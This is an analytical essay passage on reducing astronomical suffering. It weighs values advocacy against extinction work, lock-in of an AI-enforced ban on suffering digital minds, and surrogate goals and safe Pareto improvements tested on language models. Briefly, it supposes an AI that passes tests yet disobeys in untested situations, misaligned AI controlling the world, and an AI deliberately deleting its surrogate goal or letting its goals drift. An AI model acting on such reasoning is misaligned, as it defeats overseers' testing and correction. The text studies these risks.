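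But people who work on extinction usually expect ordinary human futures to be good, so their *E* is far higher than any in the table. Suppose *E* is 0.5 and one in ten decision-makers holds the value. The formula gives a threshold of 0.6 for a campaign that wins 1% more supporters. This is too low, because a convert now replaces a future that was already worth half as much. Correcting for that raises the threshold to 1.1, so for an optimist about ordinary futures, values work can lose even with no fading.

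### When the aim is less suffering

Tomasik wasn't promoting utilitronium himself. In the original forum discussion of *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, he wrote that he was more concerned about preventing awful experiences. He also has mixed feelings about work to prevent extinction, because settling space could create astronomical amounts of suffering.

For someone who cares only about suffering, the best possible future scores 0, the same as an empty universe. Say that a settled universe in which no decision-maker cares about suffering scores −1, and that concerned decision-makers prevent suffering in proportion to their numbers. The future is then worth −*P* × (1 − *U/N*). Raising *P* makes this worse, so values work beats extinction work for any *k* above zero. (Someone who also values happiness, or who expects a crueller civilisation to replace humans, may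 reach a different answer.)

The threshold of 0.1 therefore stops mattering, but the size of *U/N* now matters when choosing between values work and other ways of preventing suffering. Bob could ignore how small it was because it reduced the value of both projects equally. If 1% of decision-makers care, increasing their number by 1% prevents a ten-thousandth of the suffering in a settled universe, or a hundred-thousandth with a *k* of 0.1.

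Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* gives a reason to think that a group's influence isn't proportional to its size. Most people care fairly little about farm animals, yet many societies have basic welfare laws and require stunning before slaughter. He thinks these measures prevent a large fraction of the suffering that would otherwise occur. A small minority might win similar concessions for digital minds, especially where the suffering is a by-product that nobody wants. But factory farming is still horrific, as Baumann says, so concessions that are easy to grant can leave severe suffering in place.

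If he is right, the campaign only has to leave behind a small minority with some influence, which is easier than keeping a majority for centuries. But a small minority is also more likely to exist without the campaign, so the campaign is less likely to make a difference.

### Successors who stop caring

The gain can disappear through value drift, in which the converts' children, students and successors care less than the converts did. Tomasik relies on value drift when he answers people who trust future generations to discover the right values. He argues that evolution and competition push organisms to become more intelligent, but that nothing similar pushes them towards any particular ethics, and that values are "fleeting like the wind". He must then answer the obvious objection that values this fleeting aren't worth spreading.

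The effects of persuading individuals often fade quickly. In an experiment reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked with an AI about politics, and most of the effects on their attitudes did not persist. The exceptions included a lasting fall in one measure of polarisation. A conversation is a weak test of moral advocacy, though, because movements also give people friends, habits and careers that keep them committed.

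The historical evidence over longer periods is mixed. Baumann points to democracy, feminism and anti-racism as large changes in values that advocates helped bring about. But *The hidden complexities of “moral circles”*, an essay on strategies for widening moral concern, notes that some groups have lost moral consideration. In many places, for example, people care less about their ancestors than earlier generations did.

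The same essay points out that unpredictable change doesn't by itself make a gain fade. Suppose that concern for animals moves up or down by a random amount each year, with no tendency in either direction. If a campaign raises the starting level by one unit, the expected level in every later year is also one unit higher, however much concern fluctuates. The expected difference shrinks only if something pulls concern back towards a level that doesn't depend on the campaign. The two-state model has such a pull because each state can change into the other.

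Backlash could counteract attempts to spread a value. Baumann's example is the anti-gay preaching of the Westboro Baptist Church, which may have produced more activists on the opposing side. He expects less backlash against concern for suffering, because people who don't share it rarely organise against it. He also thinks the difference advocacy makes might grow if new activists recruit others. That could happen for a while, but a movement that grows exponentially soon runs out of people to recruit, and nobody has shown that its later size still depends on how it started.

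A gain in concern for animals can also last without extending to other beings that might suffer. Imagine that John is vegan only because he thinks cruelty to animals makes people cruel to one another, while Mary thinks animals matter but does nothing about it. The essay on moral circles tentatively favours promoting attitudes like Mary's over habits like John's, since attitudes have more influence on what later decision-makers believe. John's successors might see no reason to protect a suffering computer program if hurting it didn't make people crueller to one another.

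Even Mary's concern would have to extend from chickens to digital minds. *Moral circle expansion* (2021), a paper arguing that widening moral concern should be a priority, presents evidence that concern for some outlying groups makes people more concerned about others. The essay on moral circles expresses less confidence that concern for one group does much to increase concern for another. If it doesn't, a campaign for farm animals could succeed permanently without reducing the largest s-risks.

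### Societies that would have cared anyway

The gain also ends if everyone else would eventually have come to share the concern anyway. For example, concern for digital minds might become universal in 2300 even if nobody campaigns for it now. In that case, today's advocates only make it spread sooner, and their effect ends in 2300, although the concern itself continues.

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) measures contingency as the fraction of a feature's duration that an action is responsible for. If advocates start a concern for these beings that lasts 1,000 years, and it would otherwise have started a century later, they are responsible for 100 of those years and its contingency is 0.1.

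Policies that narrowly lose a referendum often become law later, so the vote makes less difference in the long run than it seems to. Among close referendums in US states since 1900, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force a hundred years later, but so were just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The gap between the two groups fell from 100 percentage points to about 40. Repeals and lapses account for roughly 20 of the lost points, and later adoption of the defeated policies accounts for nearly 40.

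A remaining difference of 40% after a century would be enough for Tomasik's argument, but values probably don't last as well as laws. These policies most likely survived because people stopped paying attention to them, whereas a value disappears when everyone ignores it.

Moral concern may widen even without a campaign. It has already spread from the family and tribe to larger groups, and new technology may make kindness easier. Perhaps slavery ended because industry made it obsolete, and cultured meat could make factory farming obsolete too. Baumann replies that values also influence technology, since people who care about animals are helping to develop cultured meat.

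Today's agreement about values doesn't show that societies will converge on the right ones. People with very different worldviews all value health, wealth and autonomy, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* treats this as evidence for only very limited kinds of convergence. People can agree that their own health matters and still disagree about whether a mining robot's pain matters.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is more optimistic in *Against moral advocacy* (2013). He expects human values to converge considerably as people reflect on them. He estimates that convincing another 10% of the world to share his values would increase the value of the future by less than 1% through its effect on far-future values. If influence were proportional to numbers and nothing faded, the increase might be about 10%, so his estimate implies a *k* below 0.1.

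At that point, a campaign that wins 1% more supporters, Tomasik's lowest figure, would do less than extinction work, though one that wins 10% more could still do better. But Christiano's estimate probably also reflects his view that people with other values would build a fairly good future, so taking *k* from it and then adding a high *E* would count that optimism twice.

### Competing campaigns

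Christiano considers lasting influence on values far-fetched, but his main objection is that it wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it were possible. If every group promotes its own values, much of the effort cancels out, and each group might do better by working toward something they all want.

This objection persuaded Tomasik to disown part of his essay. In a note at the top, he writes that he now disagrees with it insofar as it encourages defection in a prisoner's dilemma, where each group gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if every group does so. He makes an exception for arguments and thought experiments that help people discover what they really care about, because other groups should welcome those too.

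Baumann thinks concern for suffering mostly avoids the problem, because altruistic values are rarely exact opposites and hardly anybody wants to minimise the welfare of all beings. Someone indifferent to digital minds may disagree with a campaign to protect them without feeling much harmed by it. Protecting these minds could become more contentious once companies earn money from them, as animal welfare is for farmers. If the companies then pay for a successful counter-campaign, *k* falls, but this is the same backlash as before, and Baumann warns against counting it as a second objection.

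### Reaching a lock-in in time

Tomasik responds to the problem of fleeting values by suggesting that values could eventually become fixed. He accepts that today's values will very likely be lost to entropy or evolutionary pressure. But he thinks there is some chance that within a few centuries a single authority will control the world and be able to preserve its goals indefinitely. Separate regions of space could also preserve different goals if distance protected them from conquest. In either case, the campaign's effect would only have to last until the goals became fixed.

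He suggests counting a failure to preserve goals as a kind of extinction, by including it in *P*. This works for Bob, because neither project gets him utilitronium without goal preservation. It doesn't work for people who would value the future even without goal preservation. If goal preservation has a 10% chance, values work helps only in that 10% of cases, while extinction work also saves the ordinary value of the future in the other 90%. With *U/N* at 1% and *E* at 0.001, the threshold for *k* rises from 0.11 to 0.2.

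Lock-in can also preserve indifference or cruelty, which is a problem for people who want less suffering. Tomasik isn't sure that he wants human goals preserved, because he doesn't know whether a future under human control would contain less suffering than a more alien one.

The urgency of each kind of work also depends on when values are locked in. Someone who puts survival first can argue that preventing extinction appeals to people who disagree about almost everything else, and that extinction can't be repaired later, whereas values seem to be improving and work on them can wait. This is a good argument if values stay open to change. But if AI locks in the values of whoever controls it, those values have to be improved before then. Even with a 20% chance of extinction, humans have an 80% chance of surviving, and bad values could become permanent in many of the futures where they do.

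Self-interest gives nearly everyone a reason to want AI that obeys its owners and doesn't kill them, but little reason to protect the minds it might use as labour. That is a reason to spread concern for those minds before a lock-in, perhaps mainly among the people most likely to influence it. Persuading AI developers would require the idea to be passed on far fewer times than persuading the public and waiting for several generations to pass it on.

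The developers' sympathies might still make little difference. Indifferent developers could build systems that learn better values than their own, and compassionate ones could lose control of the technology or cut corners in a race with competitors. The essay on moral circles argues that developers' attitudes are unlikely to have an outsized influence and that advocacy aimed directly at them could backfire.

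Baumann's case for advocacy doesn't need anyone's values to last into the far future. New altruists might work on advanced AI or other pivotal technologies in the coming decades, and what they build could remain after the distribution of values has returned to its old equilibrium. Their concern would then have to last only for a career, though whatever they had built would have to persist after that.

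## Writing a safeguard into institutions enforced by AI

Those altruists might establish a law that no longer depends on anyone's concern. For example, a group of countries could agree by treaty never to create digital minds that suffer, and have AI systems enforce the ban. Even if voters lost interest and the activists died, the ban would still hold as long as the AI systems kept applying it as its drafters intended.

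Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether machines could do this for millions of years. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think AGI would let a sufficiently powerful group keep an institution loyal to almost any set of values for millions of years, perhaps trillions, but they say much less about whether anybody would want to.

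### Keeping the law and its meaning

A written ban is easy to preserve, but someone has to apply it to cases its drafters never imagined. Nobody today can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. To allow such questions, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing whole minds, either digital emulations of the drafters' brains or AI systems that have discussed difficult cases with them at length. Centuries later, an official unsure whether a new kind of program counted as a mind could start up a copy and ask it.

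Computers can store such minds almost without error. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being damaged, the chance that a majority are damaged is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. A machine that regularly compares the copies and repairs any that differ from the majority can keep the data intact for an extremely long time. This works only if the copies fail independently, so they would have to be stored in different parts of the world, where no single earthquake or meteorite could destroy them all.

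Even if the hardware stores the ban perfectly, an AI system might stop enforcing it. The system has to keep learning about the world, and learning might change its goals. Human values seem to consist of many intuitions and habits that shift with experience, and AI values may turn out to be similar. The concepts behind a goal can also change. For example, an enforcer that came to understand consciousness differently might conclude that the programs it was protecting had never suffered.

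It would then be unclear whether the enforcer had drifted or learned something. To find out, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that the institution start several fresh copies of the original stored judge, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their verdicts. If the verdict depends on the order, the judges themselves would agree that something has gone wrong. A copy that knows little about the case can also question one that has studied it for years, and report if the expert has abandoned a rule that the original thought no one should ever break. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

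For everyday enforcement, the institution can frequently return most systems to a tested state and use majority votes among similar systems to cancel out random changes. If some argument reliably turned the judges against the ban, the institution could preserve the ban by keeping the argument from them or stopping philosophical inquiry altogether, but this would also prevent anyone from discovering a form of suffering that the drafters had missed.

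All of this assumes that people can solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI system the goal they intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure of alignment and the prevention of drift than of the rest of their argument. But they think a lock-in needs only an easy version of alignment. Human-level AI would be enough, a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could keep competitors out, and the AI wouldn't have to decide every borderline case exactly as its makers would. An AI could still behave well in every test and disobey only in a situation that the testers can't simulate. To catch that, they would have to read its intentions from its internal computations. If nobody solves alignment in time, misaligned AI would probably control the world, and nobody would enforce the ban.

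The AI systems that enforce a ban on suffering digital minds might themselves be able to suffer. Constantly resetting them, or running thousands of copies of them through stressful tests, would be monstrous if done to human minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge this problem and think it may be possible to design AI systems for which such treatment is harmless. The government would have to use systems like that to avoid breaking its own law.

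### Defending the institution

Even loyal enforcers could lose a war, so the next case to consider is an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, such as a world government. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust for several years, which machines running on nuclear power could survive. Human officials couldn't bring the government down by refusing to work, since AI systems would do every essential job. Rebels would have to attack it, and the government would have the resources to assign an AI to watch each person on Earth. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that it would need that much surveillance, since it might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

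Enforcing the ban would take closer surveillance than protecting the government, because someone could torment a program on a private computer without threatening anybody in power. But suffering on the scale of an s-risk would take a lot of hardware and electricity, so an enforcer that inspected only the largest data centres could still prevent the worst outcomes, though it would miss many smaller cruelties.

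The institution would still face some threats. It might meet stronger aliens, though probably not for billions of years, and usable energy will eventually run out. A cyberattack might do more harm in a centralised world than in a divided one, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are unsure how much more. They are most confident that stability could last a few million years on Earth, because a civilisation could survive that long without any growth or new technology. They also think it more likely than not that stability could last a trillion years if no aliens interfere, and they suggest 20% as a cautious minimum for that probability.

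MacAskill adds that values could also last if rulers stopped dying, either because medicine ended ageing or because they uploaded their minds. A ruler who cared about digital minds could then protect them for as long as she stayed in power. But immortality may add little by itself. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years if nobody aged, so most evidently lose power for other reasons.

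People could also design their successors by choosing the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps one day those of their children. A generation that cares about digital minds could then build the next one to agree, rather than having to persuade it. Individuals might even edit their own minds to make a belief unshakeable. But MacAskill worries that moral progress, like progress in science, depends partly on older people dying and younger ones thinking afresh. The same technology would preserve indifference to digital minds equally well if that was the prevailing attitude when the technology arrived.

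Distance could also preserve values, as Tomasik suggested, if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. That would help protect the ban in settlements that had adopted it, but it would also keep inspectors out, so nobody could later impose the ban on a settlement that had left without it. The treaty would have to bind every expedition before departure, and there may not be much time to arrange that. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

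### How short-term power becomes permanent

A government doesn't need all this technology at the start. One that can very probably stay in power for ten years could spend them making itself secure for another twenty, then use those twenty to prepare for forty. MacAskill calls the point at which this process sustains itself "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose, for illustration, that the government has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and that the first stage lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before. Seventeen stages would last 1.3 million years in total, and the government would have about a 17% chance of surviving all of them. Its chance of surviving each stage stays the same, but the danger per year falls because it keeps making the stages longer.

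A law passed before AGI could therefore have permanent effects. MacAskill's example is the US Constitution, which has preserved some of the founders' liberal values for more than two centuries. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and built those values into institutions that AI enforces, the founders would have shaped the far future without knowing that computers would exist. *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought's 2026 paper, lists the first legal and moral framework for digital beings among the things that might have an indefinite effect in this way.

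Like the values in Tomasik's essay, the ban then only has to last until a lock-in, *T* years from now, provided that the lock-in includes it:

value ≈ initial effect × share surviving to *T* × chance that lock-in occurs and includes the ban × stakes

The initial effect is how much a campaign raises the chance that the ban is in force at the start. The stakes are the difference in value between a future with the ban and one without it.

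If the difference the campaign makes shrinks by 5% a year, 60% of it remains after 10 years and 5% after 60. In the two-state model, this happens when the yearly chance of losing the ban and the yearly chance of gaining it without the campaign add up to 5%. Without a lock-in, the share remaining after a million years would be less than 10^-22,000.

| Erosion per year | Left after 10 years | After 30 years | After 60 years |
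|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.2% |

Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a ban by two percentage points, and there is a 20% chance of a lock-in that makes the ban permanent if it is still in force. With erosion of 5% a year, the campaign raises the chance of a permanent ban by 0.24 percentage points if *T* is 10 years, but by only 0.02 points if *T* is 60. Either increase could be worth a lot if the stakes are astronomical, but the later lock-in reduces the campaign's value by 92%.

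Nobody knows *T*, and using its average would understate the ban's value. Suppose a lock-in is equally likely to come in 10 years or in 110. The average is 60 years, when 5% of the effect would remain. But 60% would remain if the lock-in came in 10 years and almost none if it came in 110, so the expected share is 30%. Most of the value of early work comes from the chance that the lock-in arrives soon.

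The third factor is easy to overestimate. A lock-in might include the ban, but its designers might have protected digital minds even without an existing law. If they would include protection in 30% of cases with an existing ban and in 10% without one, the factor is the difference, 20%. It is zero if they ignore existing law, whether because they would protect digital minds anyway or because they don't care about them.

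### Rivals, drift and upheaval

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this century may be the most important in history. He agrees that technology could remove many sources of change, such as ageing, natural disasters and rulers' limited ability to monitor their subjects. But he sees no particular reason it would end competition between societies. A government with complete control at home could still have to change because another might attack it.

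Competition especially threatens this ban. If suffering minds turn out to be cheap labour, a country that refuses to use them will fall behind one that does. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) raises the same difficulty for AI welfare rights, which would disadvantage responsible countries unless others adopted them too, and which would be very hard to verify. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who expects competition to make values drift even if engineers prevented them from changing within each AI. This can happen without any individual AI's goals changing, because AIs with more competitive goals can gain a larger share of the world.

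Karnofsky suggests several ways competition might end. The first developer of advanced AI might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or space settlements might be too hard to attack. A treaty could also work without a world government if each country built the ban into its police and military AI systems and let the others inspect them. Any of these could happen, but it would have to happen before competition eroded the ban. Karnofsky says he is "far from confident" in his reasoning about lock-in.

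Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), doubts that immortality would do much to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but it "rots", as programmers put it, and needs constant work to remain useful. Hanson thinks one set of values could rule everywhere only if some power kept its own values stable and also took over the world. The only scenario he finds remotely sufficient is a single AI very quickly outgrowing everybody else, which he considers unlikely.

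The comparison with firms is weaker than it looks, because no firm can restore its founders from a backup and let them question the current management. The point about software is stronger. An unchanging stored judge has to judge a changing world, and an institution can avoid that problem completely only by stopping all change. Hanson's doubts about a takeover are a good reason to lower the estimated chance of a lock-in, but they don't show that one is infeasible, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a dominant institution and say that most of the world's major powers could create one by agreement. Hanson also points out that even a power that ruled Earth would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, but that is long enough for nearly any purpose the ban might serve.

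Tomasik gives reasons to expect more drift from AI than from people. Programmers can alter a computer's goals far more easily and radically than anyone can alter a brain. Future AI might also be more like an economy than a single agent with one clear goal, with overall "values" that emerge from many systems and that nobody can isolate and protect. And an AI that keeps rewriting itself might corrupt its goals at any step. To have even odds of keeping its goals through a billion rewrites, it would need a failure rate below about one in 1.4 billion per rewrite. Checks against the original goals could catch some failures. A cautious institution could also refuse upgrades, but that is safe only if it has no serious rivals.

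The years just before a lock-in may be the most dangerous. New technologies have often destroyed old institutions, and AGI could compress decades of invention, war and revolution into a short time. Erosion would then depend on how much political change occurs rather than how many years pass. If a single year contained twenty years' worth of change at the old erosion rate of 5% a year, only 36% of the ban's effect would survive it. If lock-in were ten years away and one of those years were like this, 23% of the effect would remain at lock-in instead of 60%.

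Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same upheaval. Leaders who face several wars' worth of turmoil in a single year will want stability just to live out their natural lives, so they will do the most demanding parts of a lock-in early, after which extra stability may take little more effort. This doesn't help the ban much, because frightened leaders will protect their own positions first, and a ban on exploiting digital minds does nothing for their security and may deprive them of useful labour. Upheaval can therefore make a lock-in more likely while reducing the chance that it includes the ban.

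### Leaving room to correct mistakes

A permanent ban also makes its drafters' errors permanent. If they define suffering by its resemblance to human pain, the ban might allow differently built minds to suffer for millions of years. If they define it too broadly, the ban might prevent trillions of happy lives because each would include some disappointment. Today's experts don't agree on which computer programs could feel anything, so the first draft would probably get the definition wrong.

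Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a good institution might resist every kind of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Hanson warns that a central authority strong enough to protect this arrangement, by holding back competition while everyone reflects, could also impose its own values, and he thinks MacAskill overlooks this risk. An advocate for digital minds has a similar worry on a smaller scale, because allowing votes to correct the ban would also allow votes to repeal it.

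In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes making major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary. A law might expire after 20 years unless legislators renewed it, or after a certain amount of computation, which would track a fast-changing world better than the calendar does. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. More recently, the countries that founded Intelsat, a satellite communications organisation, started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

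MacAskill thinks temporary commitments suit questions that people aren't yet wise enough to answer, such as the rights of AI systems. But making the ban temporary would be risky. If it needed renewal every 20 years and legislators had an 80% chance of renewing it each time, its chance of lasting 100 years would be about one in three, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years about one in 70,000. If it lapsed, mass suffering would become legal again. It would be safer to review the ban every 20 years but leave it in force unless a majority voted to change it.

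Another way to keep options open is to delay the lock-in. For example, a new space law could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. MacAskill would also like countries to slow AI development once it becomes explosive, perhaps through mandatory safety tests or limits on new chips and power stations. Each country would be tempted to race ahead while the others waited. MacAskill is still somewhat hopeful, because political leaders have their own reasons to fear an economy that doubles every six months, and because rivals would probably notice if a country broke its promise to slow down.

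Delaying the lock-in increases *T*, so it reduces the difference that an early campaign makes. It also makes a permanent ban more likely if the ban doesn't exist yet, and less likely if it does. Suppose the yearly chance of adopting the ban is 4% and the yearly chance of losing it is 1%. After a delay of 60 years, a world that started without the ban has a 76% chance of having one at lock-in. A world that started with the ban has an 81% chance, which is 19 percentage points lower than if the lock-in had happened immediately, but it has had 60 years to correct the wording.

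## Making AI systems less vulnerable to threats of cruelty

An AI system that enforces a ban on creating digital minds that suffer has to care a great deal about whether such minds exist, and a hostile power could exploit this. It could threaten to create a billion digital minds and torture them unless the enforcer hands over some territory. The hostile power may have no interest in torture and choose this threat only because the enforcer would hate the result.

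Baumann considers threats an important source of s-risks. The worst outcome is that a threat fails and the threatener carries it out anyway, perhaps to protect its reputation or because it has programmed its systems to retaliate automatically. Some early work on s-risks tries to make this outcome harmless by changing how AI systems bargain.

### A harmless target

Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggested the basic idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann named it a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In his example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses and he makes it, nobody dies. Humans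 can't easily change their goals like this, but engineers might be able to build such a surrogate goal into an AI system.

Some invented numbers show why Bob might go along with it. Suppose Alice is an AI system protecting digital minds, and Bob demands resources worth 10 units to both him and Alice. Alice gives in to 60% of such threats. When she refuses, Bob carries out the threat, which leaves him 2 units worse off. Torture would do 1,000 units of harm, and the sphere would do none.

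| Bob threatens | Bob's expected gain | Expected loss, by Alice's original goals |
|---|---|---|
| Torture | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 406 |
| The sphere | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Bob loses nothing by switching, and Alice can give him a reason to switch by choosing a surrogate goal for which the threat takes slightly fewer resources to carry out. If making the sphere reduces his payoff by 1.9, his expected payoff is 5.24. Alice still loses resources to extortion, as Baumann acknowledges, so the surrogate goal solves only the worst part of the problem.

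The example assumes that Bob is certain about Alice's goals. Suppose he is only 90% sure that she cares about spheres, and thinks she would ignore the sphere threat if she didn't. He then expects that threat to work 54% of the time and to gain him 4.48, so he goes back to threatening torture. He could prefer the sphere threat again if he lost much less by creating the sphere, but if his confidence falls below about 87%, he would threaten torture even if he lost nothing by creating it.

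The surrogate goal also mustn't interfere with Alice's ordinary work, so Baumann picks an object that hardly ever occurs. And it should let Bob escalate his threat without returning to the original target, for example with a bigger sphere.

Baumann also wants the change to leave threats about as attractive as before. If it makes them more attractive, Alice will face more extortion. If it makes them less attractive, threateners may punish her for adopting it by targeting what she cared about before the change. But what Bob loses by carrying out each threat may change, for instance if platinum becomes cheap. Some of these losses, such as damage to his reputation, may be known only to him. Baumann (2019) models this difficulty in detail in *Surrogate goals and private information*.

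With more than two parties, the surrogate goals also have to match. A threat to torture digital minds puts pressure on everyone who cares about them, while a threat to build Alice's sphere puts pressure only on Alice. Bob might therefore prefer to threaten torture unless the others adopt related surrogate goals, and Baumann doesn't know how they would coordinate.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries both want a desert containing oil. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. If both commissions send armies, the countries go to war.

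The two parliaments can't predict what their commissions will do, but they can agree on new instructions. Each commission may send only an unarmed delegation, and must treat a clash between delegations as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions then face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should claim the desert in exactly the cases where they would have claimed it with an army, but a clash now leads only to a diplomatic dispute instead of a war.

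This argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption can fail if labels or context influence the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such an agreement can be stable if each side's instructions depend on the other's, provided that bargaining as usual would leave each side with at least what it could secure on its own. They also prove that deciding whether a given game has an improvement of this kind is NP-complete, so nobody knows a generally fast method for it.

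A surrogate goal is roughly a one-sided version, since only the potential victim has to change. But it's hard to prove to a rival that a representative's goals have changed. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that outsiders can check afterwards. The parties promise to turn each possible result of a "token game" into a particular real outcome, then play the game by writing their moves on paper.

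Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the parties pay each other as well. In one of their examples, two players each lose 9 if both dare and gain 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Their token game halves every payoff and adds 2.5, which preserves the game's structure, but the players now lose only 2 each if both dare. In tests on random games, such improvements were substantially more common and larger with payments than with earlier methods.

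This kind of improvement might still permit cruelty. In the example, the players get the payoff of −2 by randomising between a real clash and mutual swerving, with a real clash five times out of twelve. If the clash involved torturing digital minds, the agreement would prevent a little over half of the torture, whereas a well-designed surrogate goal would prevent all of it.

The parties also need a reason to participate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers agents that bargain as usual but add a clause to their strategies. If bargaining fails and both have the clause, they take a less destructive outcome that both have proposed. Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each prefers to include the clause, and neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. The proof assumes that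 the agents commit independently and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different strategies. Real AI systems might not be able to do either.

### Tests on language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published the first experiments in April 2026, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens a language model's user. The person threatens either to spend money on hurting the user, for example with negative advertisements, or to burn the same amount. The researchers aimed to make the model give in to the second threat exactly as often as it normally gave in to the first.

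Telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Further training on example responses worked best, closely followed by a method that splits the task into three separate prompts. In the first, the model checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat in the second and responds to the rewritten version in the third. The third prompt omits the fact that the original threat was harmless, so the model has no reason to treat the threat less seriously.

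The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but no one made a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by 1 to 5 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for the trained models. But GPT-3.5, an older model, refused so many of the rewrites that the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

These results show that engineers can produce the right responses in simple cases. The other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were also old by 2026, and they needed special instructions to avoid giving in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pineapple pizzas. Oesterheld and colleagues didn't test whether the behaviour survived later training or whether a threatener would believe the behaviour was real and switch targets.

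### What has to stay in place

Developers replace AI systems often, and each replacement could lose the surrogate goal. If developers trained the goal into a model, further training might weaken it. The three-prompt method keeps the goal in separate software, which developers could attach to a new model. They would have to check that the new model works with it, and anyone with access could delete the software.

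An AI that can modify itself might deliberately remove the surrogate goal. An AI that hates platinum spheres has a reason to stop hating them, because then nobody would make spheres to threaten it. Threats would then return to the original target. Alternatively, the AI could protect the spheres with another surrogate, such as a gold cube. That would do no harm as long as opponents kept track of the changes.

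Baumann suggests making the AI also care about keeping its goals unchanged, although he isn't sure how to do this without blocking useful changes. Another option is a goal that becomes active only when somebody makes a threat. He thinks the AI might then have no reason to remove the goal beforehand. The methods for storing and checking an enforcer's goals could help against accidental changes.

Whether opponents believe an AI has a surrogate goal matters even more than whether it has one. If Alice has lost the goal but Bob thinks she still has it, he threatens to make the sphere, she refuses, and he makes a useless sphere. If she has the goal but he doubts it, he threatens torture. The goal has to last mainly because opponents who can inspect an AI will eventually notice if it disappears. Every update gives them a new reason for doubt, so the AI's developers might have to prove repeatedly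 that it still has the goal.

### A short danger and a long one

This maintenance is necessary only while somebody is able and willing to make such threats. To see how much the length of that period matters, suppose an early project gives an AI a working surrogate goal, and the AI has a 2% chance of losing it each year. Summing the two-state formula over only the dangerous period gives the extra years of protection. The last column assumes an AI without a working surrogate goal has a 10% chance each year of acquiring one anyway.

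| Length of dangerous period | Protection gained if the AI would never acquire the feature otherwise | Protection gained if it might acquire it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 16.6 years (83% of the period) | 7.7 years (38%) |
| 100 years | 43.4 years (43%) | 8.3 years (8%) |
| 1,000 years | 50 years (5%) | 8.3 years (0.8%) |

A fairly fragile feature can cover most of the danger in a short dangerous period, but very little of it in a long one. The number of protected years doesn't fall as the period gets longer, though, so if the danger per year is the same in both, the project prevents at least as much harm in a long period as in a short one, while leaving far more of the problem unsolved. If the same total danger is spread over 1,000 years rather than 20, and the AI would never otherwise have acquired the feature, the project prevents only about a seventeenth as much harm.

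If a dangerous period ends without anyone carrying out a threat, the benefit of the surrogate goal lasts even if nobody maintains the goal afterwards. The danger might end because a single authority leaves no rivals to make threats, or because AI systems become so good at bargaining that they never carry out threats. Like the time of perils hypothesis, this argument assumes that a safe state will arrive and last.

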